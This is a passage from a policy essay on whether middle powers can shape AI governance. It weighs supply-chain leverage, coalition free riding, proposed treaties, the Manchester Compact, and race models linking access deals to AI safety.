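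The same scenario has the opposite effect on a few countries. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that control of a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan might therefore have more influence in Chokepoint World than in any other scenario, until the leaders replace them as suppliers. Washington would also press them hardest.

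The evidence does not clearly favour one scenario. Frontier progress was fast in 2026, which makes the two slow-progress scenarios look less likely. The gap between closed and open-weight models depends on the task. In the July tests of ability to exploit software flaws, the best closed models were far ahead of Kimi K3, while on general benchmarks open-weight models are some months behind. According to the paper, the speed of progress and the size of the gap are linked, and the world may move from one scenario to another. A treaty that takes years to negotiate could easily come into force in a different scenario from the one its drafters had in mind.

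### Would a coalition hold together?

Middle powers want different things. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has said that countries between the great powers can compete with each other for favour or combine, according to Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance*. Competing has worked well so far. The United Arab Emirates got its chips through a bilateral deal, and any coalition that asked it to give them up would have to offer something better.

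A leader also needs to win over only a few members. In the customer example, suppose every buyer insists on the safety test. If one leader persuades buyers with a fifth of the market to drop it, that leader gets 4.6 units from racing and 4.5 from staying Safe. Critics of Amadori's treaty have made the same point about American pressure on individual members. Its supporters reply that the treaty could add very heavy penalties for leaving. They also admit that the coalition needs deep agreement about the danger, because a government that joined for lesser reasons would be easy to tempt away.

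Dependence on American protection makes that pressure more effective. EU members still rely on the United States for intelligence, logistics and deterrence despite joint procurement and defence funds, according to Pacific Forum (2026). *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era* (Tewari, 2026) argues more broadly that middle powers depend on a great-power order that they criticise but cannot shape. The plan of Amadori and co-authors is the most exposed to this objection, since it might require Japan or Poland to embargo the United States, which defends them. Forethought's plan avoids the problem by offering help first, but its fallback of selling chips to China would also put American protection at risk.

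MIRI treats free riding as a serious problem. Monitoring other countries is expensive for a small economy, which gains from the treaty whether or not it helps pay for the monitoring. Companies outside the treaty can undercut those inside it, and a few researchers who move abroad could take dangerous expertise with them. MIRI proposes that members share costs, get access to common computing clusters and forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere.

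These answers are convincing if the United States and China lead the coalition, because most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with one or both. They are weaker for a coalition of middle powers. MIRI's comparison with North Korea supports them only in part, since the country faced heavy sanctions for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty but still built a bomb.

Leicht objects that governments have not understood what is at stake. He calls this the "awareness gap", and his main evidence is that the Diffusion Rule drew no serious reaction from top politicians in the countries it limited. He overstates this, since the European Commission and Poland objected at once, but he is right that few countries bargained. He names the Emirates as the exception. The order of June 2026 did get the attention of heads of government. Britain's decision to put AI first on the G20 agenda is another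 sign of awareness, though Leicht already considered Britain unusually alert.

Leicht also worries that awareness may come too late. A country with nothing else to bargain with might then block exports of ASML's machines or regulate AI heavily just to slow its progress. He calls this a desperate move that would add to global instability, but Amadori and co-authors recommend much the same thing as deliberate policy. They disagree about whether slower progress would be a loss.

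In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 24 November 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman questions the idea of middle powers acting together. He writes that smaller nations are already "dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. This is a good argument against plans that need middle powers to endure a long confrontation, but a weaker one against the Manchester Compact, which would mainly involve agreeing on standards. Rachman also reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents reached no significant agreement when they met in Shenzhen days earlier, which suggests that waiting for the leaders to settle AI safety is risky too.

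A crisis might change what governments are willing to do. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends preparing treaty texts, modular agreements and "red lines" in advance, so that governments can use them quickly after an AI disaster. Middle powers could do this work now without anyone's permission. In Tan's model, however, a smaller disaster does not stop the race. The public outcry over nuclear testing came in 1954, but the test ban treaty took another nine years, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Prepared texts would shorten such a delay only if they also settled how inspections would work.

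### More safety or better access?

Governments responded to the June 2026 withdrawal of American models mostly by asking for access. An access guarantee does not by itself make AI safer. If a leader gets the same chips, sites and customers whether it plays Safe or Fast, both payoffs rise by the same amount, so Fast is still one unit better.

Forethought's plan could affect safety by changing the size of the American lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 1 and invented figures for the lead, allied help that widened the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise safety by the same amount. If the allies carried out the threat that wins them access and helped China instead, the lead might shrink to 0.1, and safety with it. Forethought lists the chance to press both leaders for a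 pause among the benefits of stronger middle powers. It lists fiercer competition and the possibility that alarmed governments would speed up AI among the costs.

Middle powers could also set up a shared AI developer. Leicht has argued elsewhere that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of around $500 billion over four years. That would give them secure access, but it would add a third competitor to the race, which makes a disaster more likely in most of the race models.

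The two treaties aim directly at safety, and either would do far more than an access deal if it worked, because it would cap what developers could build. They are also the least likely to happen soon. The Manchester Compact is less demanding but could still raise safety investment if its standards gave buyers a reliable test. In the customer example, a test has an effect only if buyers are willing to refuse a product that fails it, and no government has yet promised under the compact to refuse such products.

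Middle powers could link the two aims by making their help conditional. A host government could supply electricity to a data centre only while the models trained there passed tests by an independent institute. The condition would have to cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, which a rule on sales misses. A host acting alone would lose some investment to more lenient countries, but developers short of electricity would have fewer places to go if several large hosts adopted the same clause. The security terms attached to the Gulf data centres show that governments can write conditions into these deals, although so far Washington has written them, to prevent Chinese access to the chips.
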